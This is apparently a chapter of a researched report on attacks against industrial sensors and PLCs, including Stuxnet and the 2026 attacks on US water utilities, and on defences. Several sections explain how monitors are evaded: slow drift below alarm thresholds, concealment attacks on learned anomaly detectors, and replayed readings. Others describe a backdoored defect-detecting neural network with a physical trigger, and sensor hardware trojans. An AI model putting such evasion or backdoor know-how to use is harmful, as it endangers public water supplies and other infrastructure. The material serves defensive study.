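Altering a controller's logic does the most harm but requires some understanding of the plant. Changing a password or a network address requires almost none and can still stop a pump. The water tower and the pump may be kilometres apart, each with its own PLC, so the pump's controller depends on level readings from the tower's controller. If the messages stop while the pump is off and the last reading was 6 metres, a badly written program keeps using that reading and leaves the pump off, and the tower is empty after 12 hours. A better program treats an old reading as a fault and runs the pump on a timer.

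### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, changed both the controllers' logic and the displayed values. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where Siemens PLCs helped control centrifuges, tall tubes that spin very fast to separate one form of uranium from another. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* attributes the worm to the United States and Israel, as is usual, though neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility.

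Ralph Langner, a German control engineer who analysed the code, described two methods of attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). One closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges, and the other changed the speed of their rotors. The force on a rotor's wall grows with the square of its speed, so spinning it a third faster raises the force by more than three-quarters.

During the valve attack, the worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the alarm software. A replay is harder to notice than a frozen number because the values keep fluctuating as real ones do. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, but outsiders can only estimate how many the worm had broken.

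### The campaign against Rockwell controllers

The intruders of 2026 had an easier task than the makers of Stuxnet, who had to get their worm into a plant that was not connected to the internet. On 7 April, six US agencies issued a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026). It describes a campaign, under way since at least March, against PLCs that their owners had left open to the internet. The American company Rockwell Automation made the PLCs, and the victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies.

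The intruders connected with the manufacturer's own programming software, as a technician would. They copied project files and altered the data on HMI and SCADA displays. A few victims suffered disruption and lost money. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also listed wiped configurations and "software-based mechanical sensor tampering", which probably means changing a sensor's value or settings inside the controller. The program processes a false number in memory the same way as one from the sensor.

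On 22 July, the FBI and its partners updated the advisory to include PLCs from Schneider Electric and Siemens among the targets. CISA also drew attention to new guidance on finding malicious changes in reusable code modules. Engineers write such a module once and call it from many places in a program. An intruder who alters the module changes what happens in all of those places, but the ladder diagram that calls it looks the same.

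### Minnesota and the July attacks

Four days later, on 26 and 27 July, a coordinated attack hit the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to a statement by the state's IT agency cited in WaterTech Online's *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a water operator in the small town of Braham arrived on Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump was not working. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the plant was offline and that the city of Plymouth switched to manual operation.

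In Braham, staff restored the controls from a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. In Plymouth, the attack affected controllers at two water towers and 14 lift stations, which pump sewage uphill.

*Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credits Braham's water tower with keeping the town supplied. A tower keeps water under pressure without electricity or software, since every 10 metres of height adds about one bar. In the example above, a 90-minute stoppage would lower the tank by only 75 centimetres. A utility that pumps straight into its pipes has no such reserve.

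The most useful primary source on the wider attacks is the FBI's notice *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with the EPA on 30 July. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The intruders had changed the network addresses and passwords of two Rockwell controller models, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. At least one organisation also found differences in its ladder logic at several sites, which suggests that the intruders did more there than lock staff out.

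Utilities told the FBI of flooding and lost pressure. Water under pressure leaks out through cracks in a pipe, but when the pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in. A fault in a pump's controller can therefore lead to a boil-water notice even if the treatment works. A Minnesota police memo obtained by CNN described loss of pressure and then contamination as the attackers' "likely desired impact" (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states*). Officials had reported no contamination.

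The harm to a utility depended partly on whether the attacked PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on how easily the plant could switch to manual operation. The FBI also noticed that several victims had similar network setups supplied by outside companies, so a method that worked on one customer could work on another. This resembles the common-cause failures described in earlier sections, with a contractor's method of installing modems as the shared element.

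CISA issued its own alert on 30 July. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that the attacks had already led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities into sustained manual operation. CISA warned that even well-defended utilities might have unrecorded cellular modems installed by contractors.

Michigan reported nine affected systems. All of them kept operating safely, a state spokesman told Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). In Clayton County, Georgia, the water authority issued a boil-water advisory after several pump stations failed. Investigators suspected an attack, according to WSB-TV's *Water supply under attack by cybercriminals*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026) reports that the authority was still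 waiting to learn the cause.

CISA later gave the first national figure, saying it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* calls these systems utilities in its title, but one utility can own several systems, and an intruder may target a system without disrupting it. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* counts at least 12 states, but notes that the federal government has not given a total. The last federal figure, from 30 July, is "at least seven".

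### Attribution and suspicion

Many headlines treat all of these attacks as Iranian. The agencies' own notices are more restrained.

| Activity | Official US attribution |
|---|---|
| Attacks on at least 75 devices, from November 2023 | CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| Campaign against exposed PLCs since March 2026 | An Iranian-affiliated group |
| Attacks on water systems in late July 2026 | None in the notices of 30 July |
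| Reconnaissance of Siemens PLCs, August 2026 | None in the advisory |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the July attacks, but that their agencies had not definitively concluded this. Lyngaas found officials wary of a false flag, an attack designed to look like someone else's work. Musheno (2026) nevertheless calls the attacks Iranian in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, a set of charts from the Washington research centre CSIS.

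Later statements did not establish who locked the controllers in Minnesota. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, testified that Iranian government hackers and their supporters were increasingly targeting sectors that include water. His testimony supports only a general pattern. In November, NDTV still described Iran's role as suspected, both in the water attacks and in an attack that remotely heated hundreds of European supermarket refrigerators, some to 49 °C.

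The timing and the choice of targets fit the spring campaign. The method is weaker evidence of a link, because anyone who finds an unprotected controller online can change its password, and the spring advisory had publicized that such controllers could be found there.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the fullest account of the Iranian group on 30 November. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of that work, *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group spent the 18 months to July 2026 setting up more than 65 computers, mostly on rented European servers, with legitimate engineering software for several manufacturers' equipment. The group, which had put slogans on operators' screens in 2023, could now copy project files, rewrite control logic and fake the values that operators see. ThreatRoundup also cites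 CISA for the claim that intruders rewrote safety logic and weakened alarms, a more serious claim than any in the April advisory.

Unit 42's list includes all eight network addresses that the agencies listed in April. This links its findings to the spring campaign, but the overlap is weaker as independent confirmation if Unit 42 began its search from the agencies' list. Unit 42's own data show a one-day scan of 16 organisations in November 2025, and exchanges in March 2026 with industrial networks belonging to US state governments and universities. Neither is evidence about the July lockouts. Siemens, which took part in the research, found no unknown flaws in its products, and the intruders looked for controllers that anyone could reach.

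Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told WSB-TV that his laboratory had found thousands of exposed controllers and alerted 7,000 institutions.

### AI-written attack scripts

In August, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency and four other bodies, described intruders who used AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers. The intruders disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and ladder logic. The controllers at risk included some safety controllers, the kind of equipment that Triton attacked in 2017.

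The agencies judge that the intruders were probably studying their targets and preparing for later attacks. The advisory does not describe any damage to a plant from this activity. It also gives no details of how the agencies recognised the scripts as AI-generated, so readers cannot check that finding from the advisory.

The NSA and its partners argue that AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed to write such scripts. This is plausible, because the weaknesses and the software libraries are public and a language model can combine them quickly. But an intruder who can change any number in a PLC's memory still has to find out which one sets the chlorine dose, and stolen project files help with that. The July attackers didn't need to know this because they changed addresses and passwords, which have the same function in every plant.

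### Where AI controls plants today

Learned controllers run some real equipment, though there are far fewer of them than ordinary PLCs. In 2018 Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and chose among those that met its safety limits. The local control system checked the actions again before carrying them out, and operators could take over at any time.

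Chemical plants have begun to use similar methods. In early 2022, a controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran part of a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and keeps those that score well. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it the following year.

More often, AI advises, for example by forecasting demand for water or suggesting a chemical dose that an operator accepts or rejects. Siemens sells a language-model assistant that drafts PLC programs for engineers to check. In each of these arrangements, an ordinary PLC still usually reads the sensors and drives the actuators, so the AI depends on it both for sensor data and for carrying out its output.

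Most experiments on falsified inputs have used simulations and robots rather than industrial plants. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Huan Zhang and colleagues trained controllers for simulated walking robots, then made small, carefully chosen changes to the position and speed readings. The robots performed much worse, although training with such changes made them more resistant. The robot arms described in the section on cameras failed in a similar way when their images were wrong.

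A water tank is easier to control safely than a walking robot because it changes slowly and a program with a few fixed limits can override a bad command. But limits like Google's check whether an action is allowed, and a false reading can make an allowed action the wrong one. For example, running the pump is allowed until the tank is full, and the AI can tell when it is full only from the level reading.

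### What an AI would have seen in July

Suppose an AI had been scheduling the pump in the example to use cheap electricity at night, by sending the PLC new starting and stopping levels. What the AI detected would have depended on which change the intruders made.

After the controller's network address changed, the AI would have received no new readings. Software often fills such a gap with the last value, here 6 metres. If the AI treated the pump as running, a steady level would imply that the town was using 75 cubic metres an hour, three times the normal amount. A good model might detect that anomaly, but checking the reading's timestamp is simpler and more reliable. Even an AI that correctly identified the problem could not have fixed it, because its commands would have gone to the controller's old address.

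A changed password might have left the readings accurate and blocked only changes to the program. The AI could then have kept working normally, with no sign of trouble until an engineer tried to log in. If the controller's logic had been altered, the AI would have received readings showing the level rising past 7 metres while the pump kept running, which is clear evidence of a fault if the level reading is accurate.

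False values in the SCADA system are the hardest case. An AI that takes its data from there receives the same numbers as the operators' screen, so asking the AI to confirm the screen adds nothing. A Stuxnet-style replay would also satisfy a model that had learned what normal readings look like, since these would be normal readings, only old ones. Something outside the PLC's reach, such as the pump's electricity meter, would be needed to contradict them. (The next section covers software that looks for such contradictions.)

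### The official guidance on AI in plants

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had considered such risks in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies ask operators to understand what AI can get wrong, use it only where it has a clear advantage over simpler tools, set rules for testing it and for who is responsible, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely.

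The agencies say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these plants. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant. They want suppliers to disclose where a product contains AI, and they want operators to be able to switch the AI off and keep the plant running.

An outward-only connection would keep a compromised AI service from becoming another route to the PLC, as an undocumented modem can. It suits an AI that gives advice better than one that controls equipment, which has to send commands back. It also does not make the data more accurate. A falsified screen can mislead the person supervising the AI too, so the supervisor needs at least one gauge whose readings do not pass through the same controller.

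The guidance also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. Those skills mattered in Plymouth, Minnesota, which fell back on manual operation. The FBI and EPA told utilities to practise manual operation, take PLCs off the public internet and set strong passwords.

They also recommend turning a controller's key switch to "run", a precaution that staff had neglected in the Triton case. This locks in the program already on the controller, so engineers must first compare that program with a trusted copy. The "run" setting generally still allows changes to ordinary targets, such as the level at which a pump stops, so an AI that adjusts only those targets can work with the controller locked. An AI that rewrites the program would need somebody to leave the controller unlocked.

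## Detecting tampering and limiting its effects

Most of the defences described so far suit one kind of sensor. The methods in this section apply to several kinds of equipment, from drones to water plants, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from laboratories and small test plants. INCIBE pointed out that customers cannot add an interference check inside a sensor themselves, and it expected manufacturers to take some time to offer sensors with one built in.

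### Switching the signal off

An active sensor sends out a signal and measures what comes back, as a lidar does with light. In 2015 Yasser Shoukry and colleagues proposed a test called PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), in which the sensor switches off its own signal at random moments. If the receiver still picks something up, the signal must be coming from somewhere else. The team tried PyCRA on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in cars, and on radio-frequency identification tags, and reported that it detected attacks on both.

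PyCRA switches off a sensor's emitter at unpredictable moments and checks that the receiver detects nothing, but an attacker can watch for these moments and stop transmitting. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) added PyCRA to an infusion pump's drop counter, which shines infrared light across the falling drops of medicine. They built a device that shone a false light at the receiver and switched it off as soon as the counter's own light went out. The device used a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts, and it bypassed the test completely.

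This works because a digital receiver checks the light only at intervals. According to a summary of *Sampling Race* by KAIST, the researchers' university, the device could react in 2.8 microseconds. PyCRA's receiver took 200,000 samples a second, or one every 5 microseconds, so both lights could be off by the next sample. A receiver that took more than about 360,000 samples a second would catch this device, but not a faster one. Frequent silences also leave gaps in the data, which can make a fast-moving machine hard to control.

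A thermometer has no outgoing signal to interrupt, but a circuit can check for interference by switching the sensor off. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe a scheme by Zhang and Rasmussen that takes samples in pairs, one with the sensor on and one with it off. A secret random bit determines which comes first, and the sensor emits no beam that would reveal the order. The reading should be close to zero while the sensor is off, so any other reading indicates interference. An attacker who transmits during only one sample of each pair has a 50% chance of choosing the right one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so 20 times in a row.

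However, this test detects only interference that enters the circuit after the sensor. If sound is shaking the mass inside an accelerometer, the false motion disappears from the reading when the power goes off, just as real motion would.

A controller can test a whole feedback loop in a similar way, by adding small random changes to its commands and checking the readings for their effects. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen mention one such design, by Muniraj and Farhood. It would expose replayed old readings, like those Stuxnet showed operators at Natanz, because they would lack the effects of the new changes. But an intruder who has taken over the controller can see the changes and could add their expected effects to the false readings. The changes must also be large enough to stand out from the noise, which makes control slightly worse.

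### Dummy sensors

A dummy sensor is a circuit that picks up interference but does not respond to the quantity the real sensor measures. *Transduction Shield* (Tu, Tida and colleagues, 2021) proposed pairing a sensor with a closely matched dummy. For a pressure sensor, this could be an identical circuit sealed off from the pressure. The dummy's output should stay constant, so a change shows that there is interference and roughly how much.

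In the first section's example of a heated room, a false 0.3 volts made the thermometer read 24 °C instead of 21 °C. Suppose the wall unit also contained a dummy sensor, with a fixed resistor in place of the thermistor. Its output should always be 2 volts, but during the attack it would be 2.3 volts. Software could subtract the extra 0.3 volts from the thermometer's signal, recover the true 21 °C and keep heating the room normally. The team tested the method against steady offsets, oscillating signals, random noise and injected speech, and reported that it could both detect the attack and correct the readings.

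The correction depends on how well the two circuits match. If the dummy picks up only 90% of the interference that reaches the real sensor, an error of 0.3 °C remains. An attacker could search for a frequency or an angle at which the two respond very differently. A signal strong enough to saturate either amplifier would also prevent the correction, because the output would no longer show how strong the interference was. The dummy could still raise an alarm.

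Dummy sensors are one of the few cases where a shared weakness helps the defender, because the dummy has to respond to an attack like the real sensor. Zhang and Rasmussen's detector for motor commands also compares two circuits, but it needs the two wires to respond differently.

Many cameras already contain a form of dummy sensor, the covered pixels that Zhang, Yang and colleagues used to detect radio interference. Given one attacked picture and one clean one, the best version of their detector would rank the attacked picture as more suspicious 99.6% of the time. It can't repair the picture, because a few covered pixels give little information about how the interference changed each of the other pixels in the row.

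### Checking readings against physics

A controller's own commands provide another reference. When the pump in the previous section's water-tower example is running, the level should rise by a metre an hour. A consistency check predicts each reading from the previous one and the latest command, then calculates the residual:

*r* = |measured − predicted|

One large residual may be a harmless glitch, so the detector keeps a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It subtracts a small allowance *b* from each residual to cover ordinary noise, and never lets the total fall below zero:

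*new total = max(0, old total + r − b)*

Suppose the controller reads the level every six minutes and, while the pump is on, predicts a rise of 10 centimetres between readings. Noise normally makes the reading differ from the prediction by up to 1 centimetre, so the designer sets the allowance at 2 centimetres and the threshold at 10. The first two rows of the table ignore the noise.

| False reading | Residual | Running total | Result |
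|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps by 15 cm | 15 cm, once | 13 cm | Immediate alarm |
| Freezes while the pump is on | 10 cm each time | 8 cm, then 16 cm | Alarm at the second reading |
| Drifts down by an extra 1 cm each time | At most 2 cm | 0 | No alarm |

In the slow attack, the reading is a metre too low after ten hours, so the pump, which should stop at 7 metres, stops at 8, when the tank is full to the brim.

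A longer prediction could catch this. If a program ignored the level sensor for ten hours and calculated the level from the pump's commands instead, its estimate would end up a metre above the reported level. But the program would also have to assume how much water the town uses. If people used 30 cubic metres an hour instead of the expected 25, the actual level would drop below the prediction by another 10 centimetres each hour, and after ten hours the gap would be a metre without any attack.

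Hongjun Choi and colleagues applied this kind of check to vehicles in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018). They modelled how each vehicle responds to commands and added the check to its control program. On eleven vehicles, including drones and ground rovers, the check detected false sensor readings, false actuator signals and altered control settings, and it added little work for the processor.

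The slow attack also works on vehicles. In *Out of Control* (2019), Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman tested it on eight vehicles, three real and five simulated. They kept the false signals small enough to stay below the threshold of such detectors, which missed attacks that could send a vehicle far off course or make it crash.

A more accurate model slows a hidden attack but does not rule it out. Choi and colleagues used a linear model, in which doubling a command doubles the predicted response. Real drones do not respond so simply in a sharp turn, so the detector needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms. Later detectors use fuller equations of motion, which allow a lower threshold. In the tank example, cutting the allowance from 2 centimetres to 1.5 would halve the rate at which an attacker could shift the reading, which would then take 20 hours to drift by a metre.

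In *PID-Piper* (2021), Dash and a different group of colleagues used a machine-learning model to predict what the ordinary controller should be commanding. The model takes over if the controller's commands differ too much from its predictions. In tests on six vehicles, three of them real, the vehicles completed 83% of their missions despite attacks.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

A plant with dozens of pumps, valves and tanks is hard to describe in equations, so many researchers train a model on records of normal operation. The model learns, for example, that the flow in one pipe rises when a certain valve opens. A model that monitors a single sensor can detect erratic readings but may miss false ones that look plausible. Comparing readings from many sensors makes plausible false readings easier to detect.

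Researchers often test these models on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its operators recorded seven days of normal running and four days that included attacks. In *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017), Jun Inoue and colleagues trained a neural network on the normal data. When the network marked a second of data as suspicious, an attack was under way 98% of the time, but it marked only 68% of the seconds during attacks.

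The 98% also depends on how often attacks occur. Attacks made up about 12% of the test data, far more than in any real plant. The published figures imply that the network wrongly marked about 0.16% of the normal seconds as attacks. At that rate, a plant that nobody is attacking would still have about 140 seconds of false alarms a day.

Erba and colleagues studied how an intruder could hide from such detectors in *Constrained Concealment Attacks* (2020). They used data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed at the same university, where a detector at first raised an alarm for 68% of the time the system was under attack. After they changed the readings of just 4 of the 82 sensors, that fell to 12%. One version of their method required no knowledge of the detector and used a second neural network, trained on normal data, to make suspicious readings look normal. The team also carried out the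 attacks in real time on an industrial testbed.

Replaying old readings worked badly unless the attacker could replace at least 95% of the values, because the recording did not match the sensors the attacker had not touched. A Stuxnet-style replay that covers only part of a plant may therefore set off more alarms than the attack it is meant to hide.

Erba and colleagues assumed an intruder who could rewrite sensor readings on the plant's network. An attacker using radio waves or sound would have to control several sensors precisely and at the same time, which is much harder.

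### A network trained to miss a defect

Someone who can alter a model's training data can make the model fail later in response to a trigger. *SHM* (2026), from the French research institute CEA-List, describes an experiment on structural health monitoring, which uses permanently attached sensors to find defects in rails, bridges and industrial equipment. In one common method, sensors send vibrations through the structure and record how a crack or hole changes them. A neural network then estimates the defect's location and size.

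The researchers fixed piezoelectric sensors, which convert vibration into voltage, to a metal plate. They planted a backdoor in the network by adding training examples that linked a particular signal pattern, called the trigger, to a wrong answer. Putting an object on the plate produced the trigger, and the network then failed to detect a real defect in over 80% of physical trials. It behaved normally on ordinary data.

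The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when the researchers added the pattern digitally. The physical version is harder because the object and the defect both disturb the vibrations, and the combined signal differs from the sum of their separate effects. The institute says its experiment is the first of its kind. The only account so far is the institute's own, which does not give the number of trials. The researchers had presented early results at a workshop in September 2025 and were still preparing a full paper.

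An attacker would need to corrupt the training data and put an object on the structure, and a metal plate in a laboratory is much simpler than a bridge. The result is most worrying for how buyers test these systems, because a network with a backdoor would pass a test on plates with known cracks but no trigger. A dummy sensor would also find no interference, because the real sensors are working correctly. An inspector could repeat the measurement after clearing the surface, or check part of the structure with a hand-held probe that does not use the same network.

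### Sensors altered before delivery

*SenTrojan* (November 2026) describes a hidden trigger built into the sensor itself. The researchers, most of them at Zhejiang University, added or adjusted a few small components in the analogue part of a sensor, which handles the signal before it is converted to a number. The altered sensor works normally until it receives a particular physical signal, such as a sound, flash of light or radio wave. It then stops working, reports a fixed false value or reports changing values that the attacker controls.

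One design adds a small circuit that monitors the sensor's signal for the trigger. The circuit can be designed to respond only to a signal that lasts long enough and matches the trigger in both strength and frequency. The other design has no separate trigger circuit. It exaggerates a flaw the sensor already has, such as the squared term that makes microphones respond to ultrasound, and can make a resistant sensor vulnerable again.

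The researchers tested 14 sensors based on six physical principles. The trigger succeeded more than 95% of the time on average. Before activation, the altered sensors' output was over 97% similar to normal, and their drift, noise and response time changed by less than 5% on average. The versions with a separate trigger circuit never activated by accident in the tests. The researchers altered these sensors themselves, so the results show that such implants work but not that anyone has sold one.

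With an implant, the attacker also does not need to transmit continuously. After a short trigger, the altered sensor can keep reporting the fixed false value, in some cases until staff reset or replace it.

An ordinary acceptance test would reveal very little, because buyers normally check that the sensor is accurate within its intended range, and the trigger can lie outside it. The researchers also made the circuit wait longer than a typical factory test lasts. Searching for the trigger by trying four kinds of signal, each at 1,000 frequencies and 10 strengths, for ten seconds at a time, would take more than four and a half days per sensor and would still miss a trigger made of two signals in a particular order.

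Comparing a delivered sensor with a trusted example is more practical. INCIBE suggests "fingerprinting", measuring small electrical characteristics that distinguish original devices from counterfeits. This could catch a sensor swapped or altered during shipping. It would not help if an insider had changed the manufacturer's design, because the trusted example would contain the same implant. An X-ray could reveal an added circuit, but not necessarily a resistor of the right size with the wrong value.

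*SenTrojan* also lists assembly and maintenance as points where someone could insert an implant, so a plant has reason to retest sensors after repairs. Buying the voting sensors for a safety shutoff from different manufacturers makes it less likely that one altered design disables them all. Consistency checks remain useful after installation because they test the reading itself, regardless of what made it false.

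### What to do after the alarm

Once a controller discards a false reading, it has to operate without one. Xiao and colleagues list integrity (readings are correct) and availability (readings arrive) as separate goals of sensor security, and discarding a reading gives up availability to protect integrity. Most research doesn't address what the controller should do next. Lu, Zhang and colleagues found only 30 papers published between 2014 and 2023 on recovery, which they define as returning the machine to a desired physical state.

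The simplest form of recovery keeps the ordinary controller but repairs its input. If the remaining sensors are enough, software can ignore the suspect one. Otherwise, it can estimate the state from the last reliable reading and the commands sent since then. Suppose the last reliable reading, taken two hours ago, showed a water level of 6 metres, and the pump has since run for one hour and stood idle for one. The level should now be about 6.5 metres. If the town uses 20% more or less water than expected, the estimate is wrong by 20 centimetres. The plant could probably run on such estimates for several hours, whereas a drone's estimated position would be far off in less than a minute.

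The estimate also has to start from a reading taken before the attack, but an alarm may sound long after the attack began. In a slow attack, the last reliable reading may be many hours old. Lu, Zhang and colleagues cite work on identifying when an attack began.

Other systems, such as *PID-Piper*, switch to a separate controller designed for recovery. That controller may have a modest goal. In one of the survey's examples, a driverless car has recovered when it is standing still in a one-metre strip at the edge of the road. A controller with only that task can be simpler than the program that drives through traffic, but it still needs a way to locate the edge of the road.

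Some attacks never trigger an alarm, so safety can't depend entirely on detection. Lu, Zhang and colleagues describe research on calculating the most harm a hidden attack could do and giving a warning before the system could become unsafe. In the tank example, the alarm threshold limits a hidden attacker to shifting the reading by at most 10 centimetres an hour. If somebody measures the level by hand every five hours and corrects the sensor, the error stays within 50 centimetres, and the tank has a metre to spare above the normal stopping level.

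Degraded operation means continuing with reduced performance. The water plant could run its pump on a timer, the furnace could hold its heater at 20 kilowatts, and a robot arm could move slowly enough for a person to step out of its way. An AI model that normally chooses the targets could stop doing so until staff have checked its sensors. Each of these fallbacks is safe only for a while. A pump on a timer, for instance, cannot respond to a burst pipe.

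Manual control works well when the process is slow and a person has a separate gauge and a direct way to operate the machine. Plymouth's water system met these conditions well enough to keep running, but the drone that crashed in 2015 did not meet them, because its pilot could not bypass the flight software.

Switching everything off is the right response for the foundry's electric furnace but not for a drone in flight. If the rotors stop at a height of 30 metres, the drone hits the ground about two and a half seconds later at nearly 90 km/h. A controlled descent at 2 metres per second takes 15 seconds, and the drone needs reliable orientation readings throughout. Its motion sensors can keep it level while it lands if the attack affects only satellite positioning. If the gyroscope is affected, the drone needs either a second gyroscope of a different model or a parachute.

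Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. If every alarm makes a drone land, someone who can only jam a sensor can choose where it lands. A designer can reduce this risk by having the drone use an estimate instead of the sensor's reading during a short disturbance, and land only if the estimate is about to become too poor to fly on. When the gyroscope reading is false, the estimate may remain usable for a second or two.
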